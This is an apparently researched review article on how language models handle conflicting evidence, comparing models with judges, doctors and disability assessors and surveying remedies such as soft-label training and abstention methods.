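Even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't show how far a contradiction should move it. Suppose one observer's belief about a coin is equivalent to having seen 3 heads and 1 tail, and another's to having seen 30 heads and 10 tails. If both predict the next toss from the share of heads, both give heads a 75% chance. If they then see the same new tosses, and the share of heads in those tosses isn't 75%, the first observer's estimate should change more.

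| Prior counts (heads : tails) | Prediction now | After 4 tails | After 16 tosses with 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 3/8 = 38% | 7/20 = 35% |
| 30 : 10 | 75% | 30/44 = 68% | 34/56 = 61% |

The first observer now expects tails, while the second still expects heads. Neither has made a mistake, because the second observer's belief is equivalent to ten times as many observations as the first's.

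Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use this idea to measure the evidential weight of a model's belief. They add m new tosses and estimate how strongly the new prediction depends on the old proportion of heads (a) and on the proportion in the new tosses (S). The weight is

w = m × a / S.

For the second observer and 16 new tosses, a is 40/56 and S is 16/56, so w is 40. For the first observer, a is 4/20 and S is 16/20, so w is 4.

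The researchers gave nine open-weight models 64 tosses, either as a full list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts. Both formats contain the same evidence, so an ideal observer would give each a weight of 64. The researchers asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. The table shows the weights for four of the models.

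| Model | Next 100 tosses: list | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: list | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. In the most direct test, the researchers selected lists and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

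Li and colleagues conclude that models work out the weight of their evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. Results from models that reasoned in writing support this explanation. Once these models had written out the counts, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. When they miscounted, their answers followed the wrong count. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the list's weight.

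Coin tosses are much simpler than documents, whose reliability and independence are usually unknown. But the coin experiments show that asking a model for its current probability can't establish whether it will change its answer too easily when contradicted. People have a related weakness. Research by Griffin and Tversky (1992), cited by Li and colleagues, found that people's confidence depends more on how one-sided the evidence is than on how much of it there is. Script concordance tests examine a similar situation in doctors, when a new finding contradicts a likely diagnosis.

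### Overconfidence by task and by measure

How overconfident a model appears can depend on whether researchers let overestimates and underestimates cancel out or measure only the size of each error. On the general trivia questions, people underestimated their scores afterwards by 1.8 answers on average, while ChatGPT overestimated its own by 3.4. But the typical person's estimate was off by 3.7 answers and ChatGPT's by 3.4, which is not a significant difference. People's errors partly cancelled out in the average because some guessed too high and others too low, whereas ChatGPT mostly guessed too high.

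Whether an answerer is overconfident also depends on the difficulty of the task. An answerer who always reports 85% confidence is overconfident on a test where they get 60% of the answers right and underconfident on one where they get 95% right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds this pattern in models, and psychologists have known of it in people since the 1970s. High stated confidence is common in models but not universal. Claude Sonnet underestimated its score on the general trivia questions both before and after answering, and FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes excessive caution in forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6 and other systems.

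People are no better on several of these measures. *CogBias* (2026) summarises classic research in which answers given with 98% to 99% confidence were often right less than 80% of the time, and paying people for accuracy did not remove their overconfidence. On the general trivia questions in Cash and colleagues' study, people's confidence did not separate right from wrong answers (type-2 AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Claude Sonnet). In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels naming the source of a faulty argument, which are unrelated to its logic, biased people's judgements of it more than models'.

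## Judges, doctors and assessors: professional decisions on conflicted cases

Judges, doctors and disability assessors often have to reach one decision when the evidence, or the principles for weighing it, supports more than one. Researchers have given language models some of the same cases, so the models can be compared with trained professionals instead of the annotators who label online comments.

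### Precedent against sympathy

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Each judge received one of two real precedents, either one that required this proof and so favoured reversing the conviction, or one that did not and so favoured upholding it. Each judge also read about a defendant who had either worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly mocked the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn considered this difference legally irrelevant. In two of the four combinations, precedent and sympathy favoured opposite outcomes. They later gave the same case to 91 law students.

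In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the case 100 times, 25 for each combination. The trial judgment was too long for the model to process, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The rates are calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
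|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Favours conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Favours reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Favours reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges and GPT-4o differed greatly only in the first row, where precedent supported the conviction of a sympathetic man. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o and the students as formalists, who decide by legal rules alone, and the judges as realists, who also respond to moral and practical considerations.

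GPT-4o was not a strict formalist, however. It upheld 98% of convictions when precedent favoured conviction, but still upheld 76% when precedent favoured reversal. This gap of 22 percentage points is smaller than the students' gap of about 32. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may generally tend to uphold lower courts' decisions.

The evidence about the judges is weak, because the rates imply only six to ten judges in each row. Overall, they upheld the conviction more often when precedent favoured reversal (86%) than when it favoured conviction (65%), which neither formalism nor sympathy explains. Three judges voted to reverse even though they had argued in writing for upholding. The rates imply only eight reversals in total, so these slips could account for much of the sympathy effect, unless the published figures already correct for them.

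No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, so a reader could not have learned from them that sympathy had affected the decisions. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account, it often acknowledged the defendant's later conduct but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to apply legal realism, it used policy arguments to defend the precedent and still upheld the conviction. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, and it then agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards human behaviour, although sympathy had the opposite effect on the judges.

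They also repeated the original experiment with other models and temperature settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were still far from the students', differing by an average of 33 points, compared with 58 to 60 from the judges'. Someone who always followed precedent would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed precedent far more strictly than the students did.

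### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute more typical of their work than a war-crimes appeal. A woman is severely injured in a car accident and sues the friend who was driving. Her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life entitle her to $750,000 under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which caps such damages. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

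In some versions, the court was in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it was in South Dakota, where a more flexible standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states while both people lived in the other, so the rule and the standard led to opposite results. The researchers also varied which person was more sympathetic.

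In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 each of the eight versions 25 times. The model chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

| Court | Expected answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska law, full damages | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
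| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law, capped damages | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law, full damages | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas law, capped damages | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges chose Nebraska law in 70% of the cases that called for it and in 68% of the cases that called for Kansas law. As a group, they mostly chose full compensation, whichever law they should have applied. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion.

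Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer in every run, GPT-4o in 90%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was the expected answer under the standard but not under the rule.

### Errors or good judgement

The written opinions suggest that many of the judges made mistakes. Under the South Dakota standard, 26 judges departed from the expected answer, and 14 of them wrote that the two people lived in different states. This was true by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened.

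Other departures look deliberate. Both judges who refused to apply the cap under the Wyoming rule invoked a public-policy exception. According to legal realists, judges depart from rules to avoid unjust results, and this helps the law develop and keep public support. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018. In 2019, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. That ruling shows that objections to the cap had some legal weight, though it doesn't make the judges' decisions correct under the law they had to apply.

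Posner and Saran also question whether the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. The standard allows a court to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, as well as where the people lived. One judge justified applying Kansas law because the driver rented the car there and the woman received treatment there. If only the Wyoming rule has a definite answer, the comparison is 100% for GPT-5 against 77% for the judges, a figure based on just 13 people. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard would then mean that it always gave the same answer to a question on which competent judges can disagree.

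Posner and Saran treat GPT-4o's resemblance to law students as evidence against it. In a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But this argument holds only if the professional judges decided the case better, which is the point in dispute. The students could have been right about precedent in this case even if they lacked the experience to run a trial or assess a witness.

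Models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another, so the advice can depend on the choice of model. Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment in which five models advised on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arose and damages would fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time.

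### How far a new finding should move a diagnosis

Doctors face a similar conflict when a new finding contradicts the diagnosis they have in mind. Medical educators test their response with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds one finding. The test-taker rates, usually on a five-point scale, how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the case for the treatment. A panel of experts answers first, and each answer's score is usually the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

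Suppose a patient becomes breathless after a long flight and a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, but an ultrasound scan finds no clot in the legs. If 20 experts judged how the scan result changes the likelihood of a clot in the lung, the scores might be as follows.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 4 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Less likely | 10 | 10/10 = 1 |
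| No change | 6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| More likely | 0 | 0 |
| Much more likely | 0 | 0 |

Because the experts disagree, a randomly chosen member of this panel would score only 0.76 on average. A model that scored 76% on such questions would therefore match a typical expert. The scoring gives partial credit to minority opinions, but a model would still score highest by always naming the majority's answer, and it would gain nothing by reporting that the experts are divided.

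*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint by McCoy and colleagues later published in *NEJM AI* (2025), uses 750 such questions from ten medical datasets. It compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (who have completed it).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | 58.5% |
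| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% |

The models did at least as well as students on several of the tests, but not as well as senior residents or attending physicians. The reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, although it usually does better on medical benchmarks.

AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the study attributes the models' weak performance to overconfidence, which would lead to too many extreme answers on a five-point scale. In the example, a model that chose "much less likely" would have moved in the right direction but still lost 0.6 points. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* says that models make two opposite errors. They give too much weight to trivial details, and they fail to revise their conclusions when information about a patient changes. It adds that some methods of tuning models to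 be more helpful worsened their overconfidence.

### Diagnosis from sparse records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about models in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses for 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, using their written records at three stages of care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and usually said they couldn't tell when asked to guess. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

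| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when the records contained the least information. It fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission. Both physicians worked at specialist level, but two people can't represent the profession, and the two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

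Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. Similarly, o1 was least accurate at triage. Its lead over the physicians was still largest there because they lost even more accuracy when they had little information.

The study's other five experiments use written cases and mostly compare models with results from earlier research. In one, o1-preview's median score for treatment decisions was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the physicians in these comparisons had different cases and different graders. The difference in graders does make the size of the gap uncertain. The objection about cases doesn't apply to the treatment decisions,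 because the model and the physicians answered the same five cases.

### Why the medical results can both hold

The models did poorly on script concordance tests but well in the emergency department, and their age doesn't explain the difference. McCoy and colleagues tested an early version of o1 among other models, and McCoy also co-authored the emergency study.

Differences between the tasks are a better explanation. A list of diagnoses scores well if it includes the right one, even if the model has misjudged how likely each condition is. Wide knowledge of diseases especially helps when a record contains only vital signs and a few symptoms. A script concordance question supplies the diagnosis, and the model must judge how much one finding should change its likelihood. A model can therefore name the right disease and still misjudge how much the next test result matters. Triage records are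 also sparse rather than contradictory, so the emergency study doesn't directly test how a model handles conflicting findings.

The studies also used different standards. The emergency study compared each list with a target diagnosis, while script concordance scores depend on the opinions of an expert panel. If the panel shares a mistaken belief about a medical test, a model that interprets the test correctly loses points.

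Another experiment by Brodeur and colleagues suggests this is possible. They used data from 553 clinicians who had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five cases. An expert panel had set the reference probabilities from published research. In a case of suspected heart disease, o1-preview's estimate after the test was much closer to the reference than the clinicians' estimates. Across the five cases, the clinicians' estimates also varied much more than the models' estimates. Five cases are too few to explain the low script concordance scores. However, researchers could score the same questions against both a panel's opinions and published probabilities to see how often the two standards disagree.

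### Humility and coherence in disability assessments

Assessors at Poland's disability boards must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care because they have little capacity for independent living. Their decision affects the family's income and access to services. It depends on whether the person can meet their "basic life needs" without help, a phrase that assessors have to interpret.

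In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave invented descriptions of people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models. Each human expert assessed ten cases. For every case, participants rated the person's functioning on a five-point scale and decided whether the person needed long-term care. The researchers also changed the order of the information or the facial expression in an attached photograph. Neither change significantly affected people or models, although both may have been too subtle to do so.

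A questionnaire then measured intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong and to reconsider them. On a scale from 9 to 45, the models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, but the models' decisions were no more coherent than the experts'. The researchers found no significant relationship between ratings of functioning and decisions about care in either group, and participants with higher humility scores did no better. Wodziński and colleagues caution that a model's humility score may only reflect training to sound modest. A model's description of itself, like its stated confidence, is weak evidence of how it will decide.

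The finding about coherence has a weakness, because the analysis seems to compare participants' overall ratings with the number of people they approved for care. Two assessors could each approve care for the four people they rate lowest, with one rating everybody a point higher than the other. Both would be perfectly coherent, yet their ratings would differ while their numbers of approvals were the same. A better test would check whether each assessor approved care for the people they rated lowest. The samples were also small, and the analysis counted repeated runs of the same model as separate participants.

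The clearest difference was over the meaning of "basic life needs". Physicians approved care for an average of 3.7 people and psychologists for 5.4, although the two professions rated functioning similarly. In interviews, most physicians defined basic needs as physical functions and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking. Most psychologists also included emotional, social and communication needs. The models approved care for an average of 3.6 people, and their definitions mostly resembled the physicians'. Only two models mentioned psychological or social needs, and then mainly as a way to express physical needs or stay safe.

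Medical facts cannot show which definition is right, because the disagreement is about what the support is for. A board that used one of these models for a second opinion would usually get the physicians' interpretation again. Wodziński and colleagues used plain instructions and did not test whether the models would adopt a broader definition if the prompt included one.

### Rule, panel or outcome

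The ranking of models can reverse depending on whether the standard is agreement with human judges or strict application of the law. In the war-crimes case, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human judges, with an average difference of 7 percentage points at one temperature setting, which made it a better choice than Gemini 3 Pro for imitating them. But it would have been a poor choice for applying the law strictly, because in the car-accident case it tied for the lowest rate of legally expected answers and never followed the Wyoming rule.

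A legal rule is a good standard for scoring answers when it determines one answer, as the Wyoming rule does apart from possible exceptions. A flexible standard or a phrase such as "basic life needs" works less well, because the researcher has to choose an interpretation and then score everyone else against it. An expert panel can represent several defensible opinions. But if researchers score models by their agreement with a panel, they can't find that a model is better than the panel, and the result depends on who sits on it. A panel of Polish psychologists would probably have scored the models lower than a panel of physicians.

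Outcomes can reveal errors that a whole profession shares. Posner and Saran describe a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted this risk better than judges did, and using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. But some judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the offence. Outcomes can settle whether a model or a judge decides better only if everyone agrees on which outcome matters. For some decisions, such as whether an appeal court should uphold a war-crimes conviction, no later event will show which answer was right.

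The age of the models limits these comparisons. GPT-4o, o1 and the models in the script concordance preprint all date from 2024. In Smithsonian magazine's report on the emergency study, one of o1's evaluators calls it "ancient history". In the car-accident case, newer reasoning models generally followed the law more closely than GPT-4o, so its results probably understate how strictly current models apply rules. In the script concordance preprint, the newer o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, so those results show no similar trend. The disability study included more recent systems, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so outdated models are a less likely explanation for its results.

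## Tests of remedies, and what they show about the causes

A remedy can test a suspected cause. If researchers change one part of a model's training or use and the model then handles conflicting evidence better, that part probably contributed to the problem. The inference is weaker when several things change at once, or when the remedy only compensates for a fault, as glasses do for poor eyesight.

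### More parameters

A model may follow the wrong cue because it is too small to work out which one the question asks about. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on 4,410 questions about images whose cues agreed or disagreed. "Computation" here means the number of parameters, which ranged from 1 to 110 billion in the open models, not longer reasoning. One image shows a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Another shows a giraffe in the ocean, with a question about its natural habitat. Harder "squared" versions add a second conflict to each item.

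On average, accuracy fell from 85.2% when the cues agreed to 56.7% when they disagreed, and from 63.4% to 29.7% in the squared versions. The table gives the results for some of the individual tasks.

| Conflict | Cues agree | Cues disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ink colour, against the word | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Object, against a word written over it | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Knowledge, against the scene shown | 95.1% | 69.4% |
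| Visible attribute, against a written description | 97.1% | 56.2% |
| Squared: ink colour, against the word | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Squared: object, against a word written over it | 71.9% | 26.5% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. All ten of its standard tasks have an accuracy above 85.2% when the cues agree, so 85.2% can't be their average. The text also describes a drop of more than 40 percentage points on flanker tasks, but the breakdown shows a drop of only 1 to 4 points. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is uncertain.

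Most models were better at reading than at recognising objects. On the same images, the models named the written word correctly 82.0% of the time and the object 72.1%, and 35 of the 47 did better on the word by more than 5 percentage points. When the images tested ink colours instead of objects, 37 of 43 models did about equally well at naming the word and the colour.

Larger models almost closed the gap on the standard Stroop and flanker tasks. On the squared versions, small models guessed, both when the cues agreed and when they disagreed. Larger models did better than chance when the cues agreed but worse than chance when they disagreed. A word can mislead a model only if the model can read it, so greater ability can at first produce more errors. Wang and colleagues compare this with people who must answer at a fixed moment. People guess when they have under 200 milliseconds to process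 the image, make systematic errors with up to about 400, and resolve the conflict with longer. Even the largest models did not resolve the conflict on the squared tasks.

Limited capacity therefore explains some failures on easy conflicts. However, the models also differed in design and training data, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of size. It didn't measure confidence either, and a model that names the right object more often may be no more likely to mention the misleading label.

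### Training models to assess each document

*From Facts to Conclusions* (Jain, Mehrishi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn a procedure for handling documents that disagree. The study fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on fewer than 1,000 questions with retrieved documents. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning in three stages. First, it judges whether each document supports an answer, partially supports one or is irrelevant. Then it names the type of conflict, using the five categories of Cattan and colleagues. Finally, it plans an answer that suits that type. If the documents don't contain enough evidence, it must decline to answer.

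An early version of the paper, from December 2025, reported that training raised one Qwen model's share of correct answers from 6.9% to 88.3%. The revised version, with a larger test of 736 questions, does not support a gain of that size, because the same model stated the right answer 56% to 76% of the time before training, depending on the prompt.

In the revised version, the researchers also trained two of the models on the same questions and final answers without the traces, as a control. The table gives percentages for a 40-word prompt with an instruction to answer only from the documents and rules for when to decline. Refusal F1 combines the share of the model's refusals that were necessary with the share of necessary refusals that it made.

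| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: untrained | Answers only | With traces | Qwen2.5 7B: untrained | Answers only | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal F1 | 1.5 | 79.6 | 93.4 | 3.1 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| Claims with a cited, supporting document | 7.4 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 3.1 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
| Expected kind of answer for the conflict | 74.3 | 72.1 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| Right answer given as the model's own | 71.0 | 69.6 | 71.4 | 75.7 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

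Training on answers alone produced most of the improvement in declining. The untrained models rarely declined, even with instructions in the prompt on when to do so, so they mainly lacked practice. This result fits the hypothesis that ordinary training encourages guessing, but it is not a direct test, because the researchers added examples of declining instead of changing how training scores a wrong answer. The traces added another 14 points, but the models trained with them also saw a few extra questions and separate exercises in judging documents and naming conflicts. Those exercises might have helped even if the models had not written traces before answering.

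Declining to answer is also a different skill from handling disagreement. The 128 questions that required a refusal lacked sufficient evidence, and under the instructions, disagreement alone was no reason to decline. The measure most relevant to conflict is how often the model gave the expected kind of answer, such as a neutral summary of opposing opinions. Across four models and three prompts, this rate rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the average gain over all 12 was only about 5 points. The share of right answers rose in 7 of the 12, which is close to what chance would produce.

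Telling the trained models the correct type of conflict raised their share of expected answers by only 1.3 points. In Cattan and colleagues' experiment, the same information helped Gemini 2.5 Flash far more when the conflict was between opinions. The results are compatible because the trained models had already practised naming the type, and the 1.3 points are an average over all five types.

A panel of three language models judged whether each answer was of the expected kind. Four members of the research group reviewed 350 answers to check these judgements. The next table gives chance-corrected agreement.

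| Type of conflict | Between two people | Between people and the model panel |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Compatible answers | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Conflicting opinions | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Outdated information | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Misinformation | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Scores for individual types of conflict are therefore trustworthy mainly for conflicting opinions. On misinformation, people agreed well with one another but hardly at all with the panel, so a higher score could reflect how the panel scores more than better answers. The people and the panel agreed much better on whether documents supported a claim (0.78) and whether the model had stated the right answer (0.79).

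### Training on human label distributions

The usual way of training a classifier discards disagreement among annotators before training starts. If 70 of 100 annotators label an item A and 30 label it B, the dataset often records only A. The loss is then −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to A. If the dataset keeps both shares, the loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to A | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the human shares |
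|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

When the training target is the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, but when the target is the human shares, the loss is lowest when the model gives that label 70%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, names training on single labels as one reason standard models are badly calibrated. It also describes a cheaper alternative, label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the recorded label to the others. But smoothing treats every item alike. It might turn a target of 100% into 95% whether annotators split 70–30 on an item or all agreed, so the model still can't learn which items people dispute.

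In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 human labels for each image in a set of small photographs and trained networks on the share of people who chose each label. Fine-tuning one network on these shares instead of the original labels lowered its loss against people's labels from 0.51 to 0.28. Training on single labels drawn at random in proportion to the shares worked equally well, as frequency matching predicts.

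*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) supports the method beyond photographs. It compares the two kinds of training on one set of images and two sets of texts, and measures the result with KL divergence, which is the loss in the last column minus its lowest possible value. For a model that gives A 95%, this is 0.93 − 0.61 = 0.32. Training on human shares lowered the divergence by 32% on average, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

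Neither comparison shows that the shares themselves make the difference, because collecting more labels also corrects mistakes, and a network might improve for that reason alone. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They asked 480 people to say "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit in an image, and collected about six responses per image. Some of the digits were handwritten. The others were computer-generated blends of two digits, originally labelled by another network. The researchers then trained the same small networks on the original labels, on the new majority label and on the full human shares. The table shows one network's results on images the annotators disagreed on.

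| Training labels | Handwritten: accuracy | Handwritten: KL divergence | Generated: accuracy | Generated: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human shares | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the labels preserve the minority's answers. Keeping those answers raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points and cut the divergence by about half or more. The divergence hardly changed on images that everyone labelled the same way, so the network had not become less confident about everything. This is the cleanest test of a cause among these remedies, and it shows that majority labels can produce confidence that people don't share.

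A network had produced the original labels for the generated digits, which also spread probability over several answers. Models trained on these labels matched human judgement less well than models trained on single majority labels chosen by people. Replacing annotators' labels with another model's probabilities may therefore add uncertainty in the wrong places.

Pavlovic and colleagues tested the method only on digits with small networks, and they caution against assuming the same gains in medicine or language. The method also trains a model to reproduce people's answers, whether or not they are true. This works well for judging whether a comment is offensive, but poorly for a question about a historical date. If 70% of annotators share a misconception about the date, the model learns to assign the false answer a probability of 70%.

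### Language guidance for image classifiers

Single labels leave out similarities between classes as well as disagreement. The label "car" doesn't indicate that a car is more like a lorry than like a keyboard, so a network may learn any visual pattern that predicts the label, including texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tests two ways of adding this information from a language model whose weights stay fixed. In explicit guidance, a network learns to match the similarities between its image representations to those between written descriptions of the images' classes. In implicit guidance, the image data pass through a block of the language model before classification.

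Both methods made classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape when the two conflicted, as in an image of a car with the texture of a keyboard. They also reduced reliance on misleading associations. In one test, most of the training photographs showed either blonde women or men with other hair colours, and the networks then had to identify the sex of people who broke this pattern.

| Test images | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
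|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Waterbirds shown on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The training signal thus helps determine which cue a network relies on. Geirhos and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by training a network on repainted photographs. Language guidance does not remove the problem, since even the best network misclassified about 80% of waterbirds shown on land. The guidance also changes only which cue determines the answer. A classifier that answers "car" instead of "keyboard" agrees better with people, but its output still does not show the user that the cues conflicted.

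### Declining when every answer agrees

Some systems ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer if all the responses agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from a single model. When the answers differ, the system retrieves documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, the first eight answers from a system built on Qwen3-8B were unanimous on 59% of the questions, and 100 of these 746 unanimous votes (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79% of unanimous votes were wrong.

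Eight samples from one model can all repeat the same false claim, as copied documents can, so their agreement adds little evidence. The researchers' method, ProbeGuard, therefore looks for other signs of error. It checks whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support one another. It then searches for documents that support a different answer and has the model answer eight more times with those documents in the prompt.

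Across three sets of questions, this counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous votes but only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The documents caused the changes, since an instruction to play devil's advocate without documents overturned none of the 746 votes, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1% of the wrong ones. On MedQA, counter-evidence with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of wrong votes (about 12) and 3.6% of right ones (about 23), so a system that simply adopted each new answer could do more harm than good. ProbeGuard instead uses the responses to decide which questions to pass to a clinician.

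The system combines the two checks into a score and answers only when the score is above a cut-off. The researchers choose the cut-off using questions with known answers, by testing whether the system makes too few errors for an unacceptable error rate to be plausible. For example, suppose the system answers 100 questions above a cut-off and gets 6 wrong. If its true error rate were 15%, it would make 6 or fewer errors only about 0.5% of the time. The actual test is stricter because it considers several cut-offs.

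The resulting guarantee covers the average error rate among the questions the system answers, so it does not apply to an individual patient. It holds with a probability chosen in advance, and only if future questions resemble those used to set the cut-off. A hospital whose mix of cases changes would therefore have to set the cut-off again.

With a limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Out of every 100 MedQA questions, about 59 produce a unanimous vote, and 8 of these votes are wrong. ProbeGuard answers about 33 of the 59, with 3 errors. It withholds the other 26 answers, and about 21 of those would have been right.

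Part of this loss comes from limited data rather than doubtful answers. The error rate among all unanimous votes was below 15%, but there were too few questions to establish this with the required confidence. With more questions for setting the cut-off, ProbeGuard could answer 89.2% of the unanimous questions under the same 15% limit. Under a 10% limit, it could answer only 21.9%.

The method makes the whole system better at indicating when its answers can be trusted, but it does not improve the model's own stated confidence. On MedQA questions where the votes were unanimous, that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.69 for ProbeGuard's combined score. Adding the probability of the model's text raised the AUROC to 0.73. Wang and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and have not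 yet tested the system with clinicians.

### Causes that still lack a direct test

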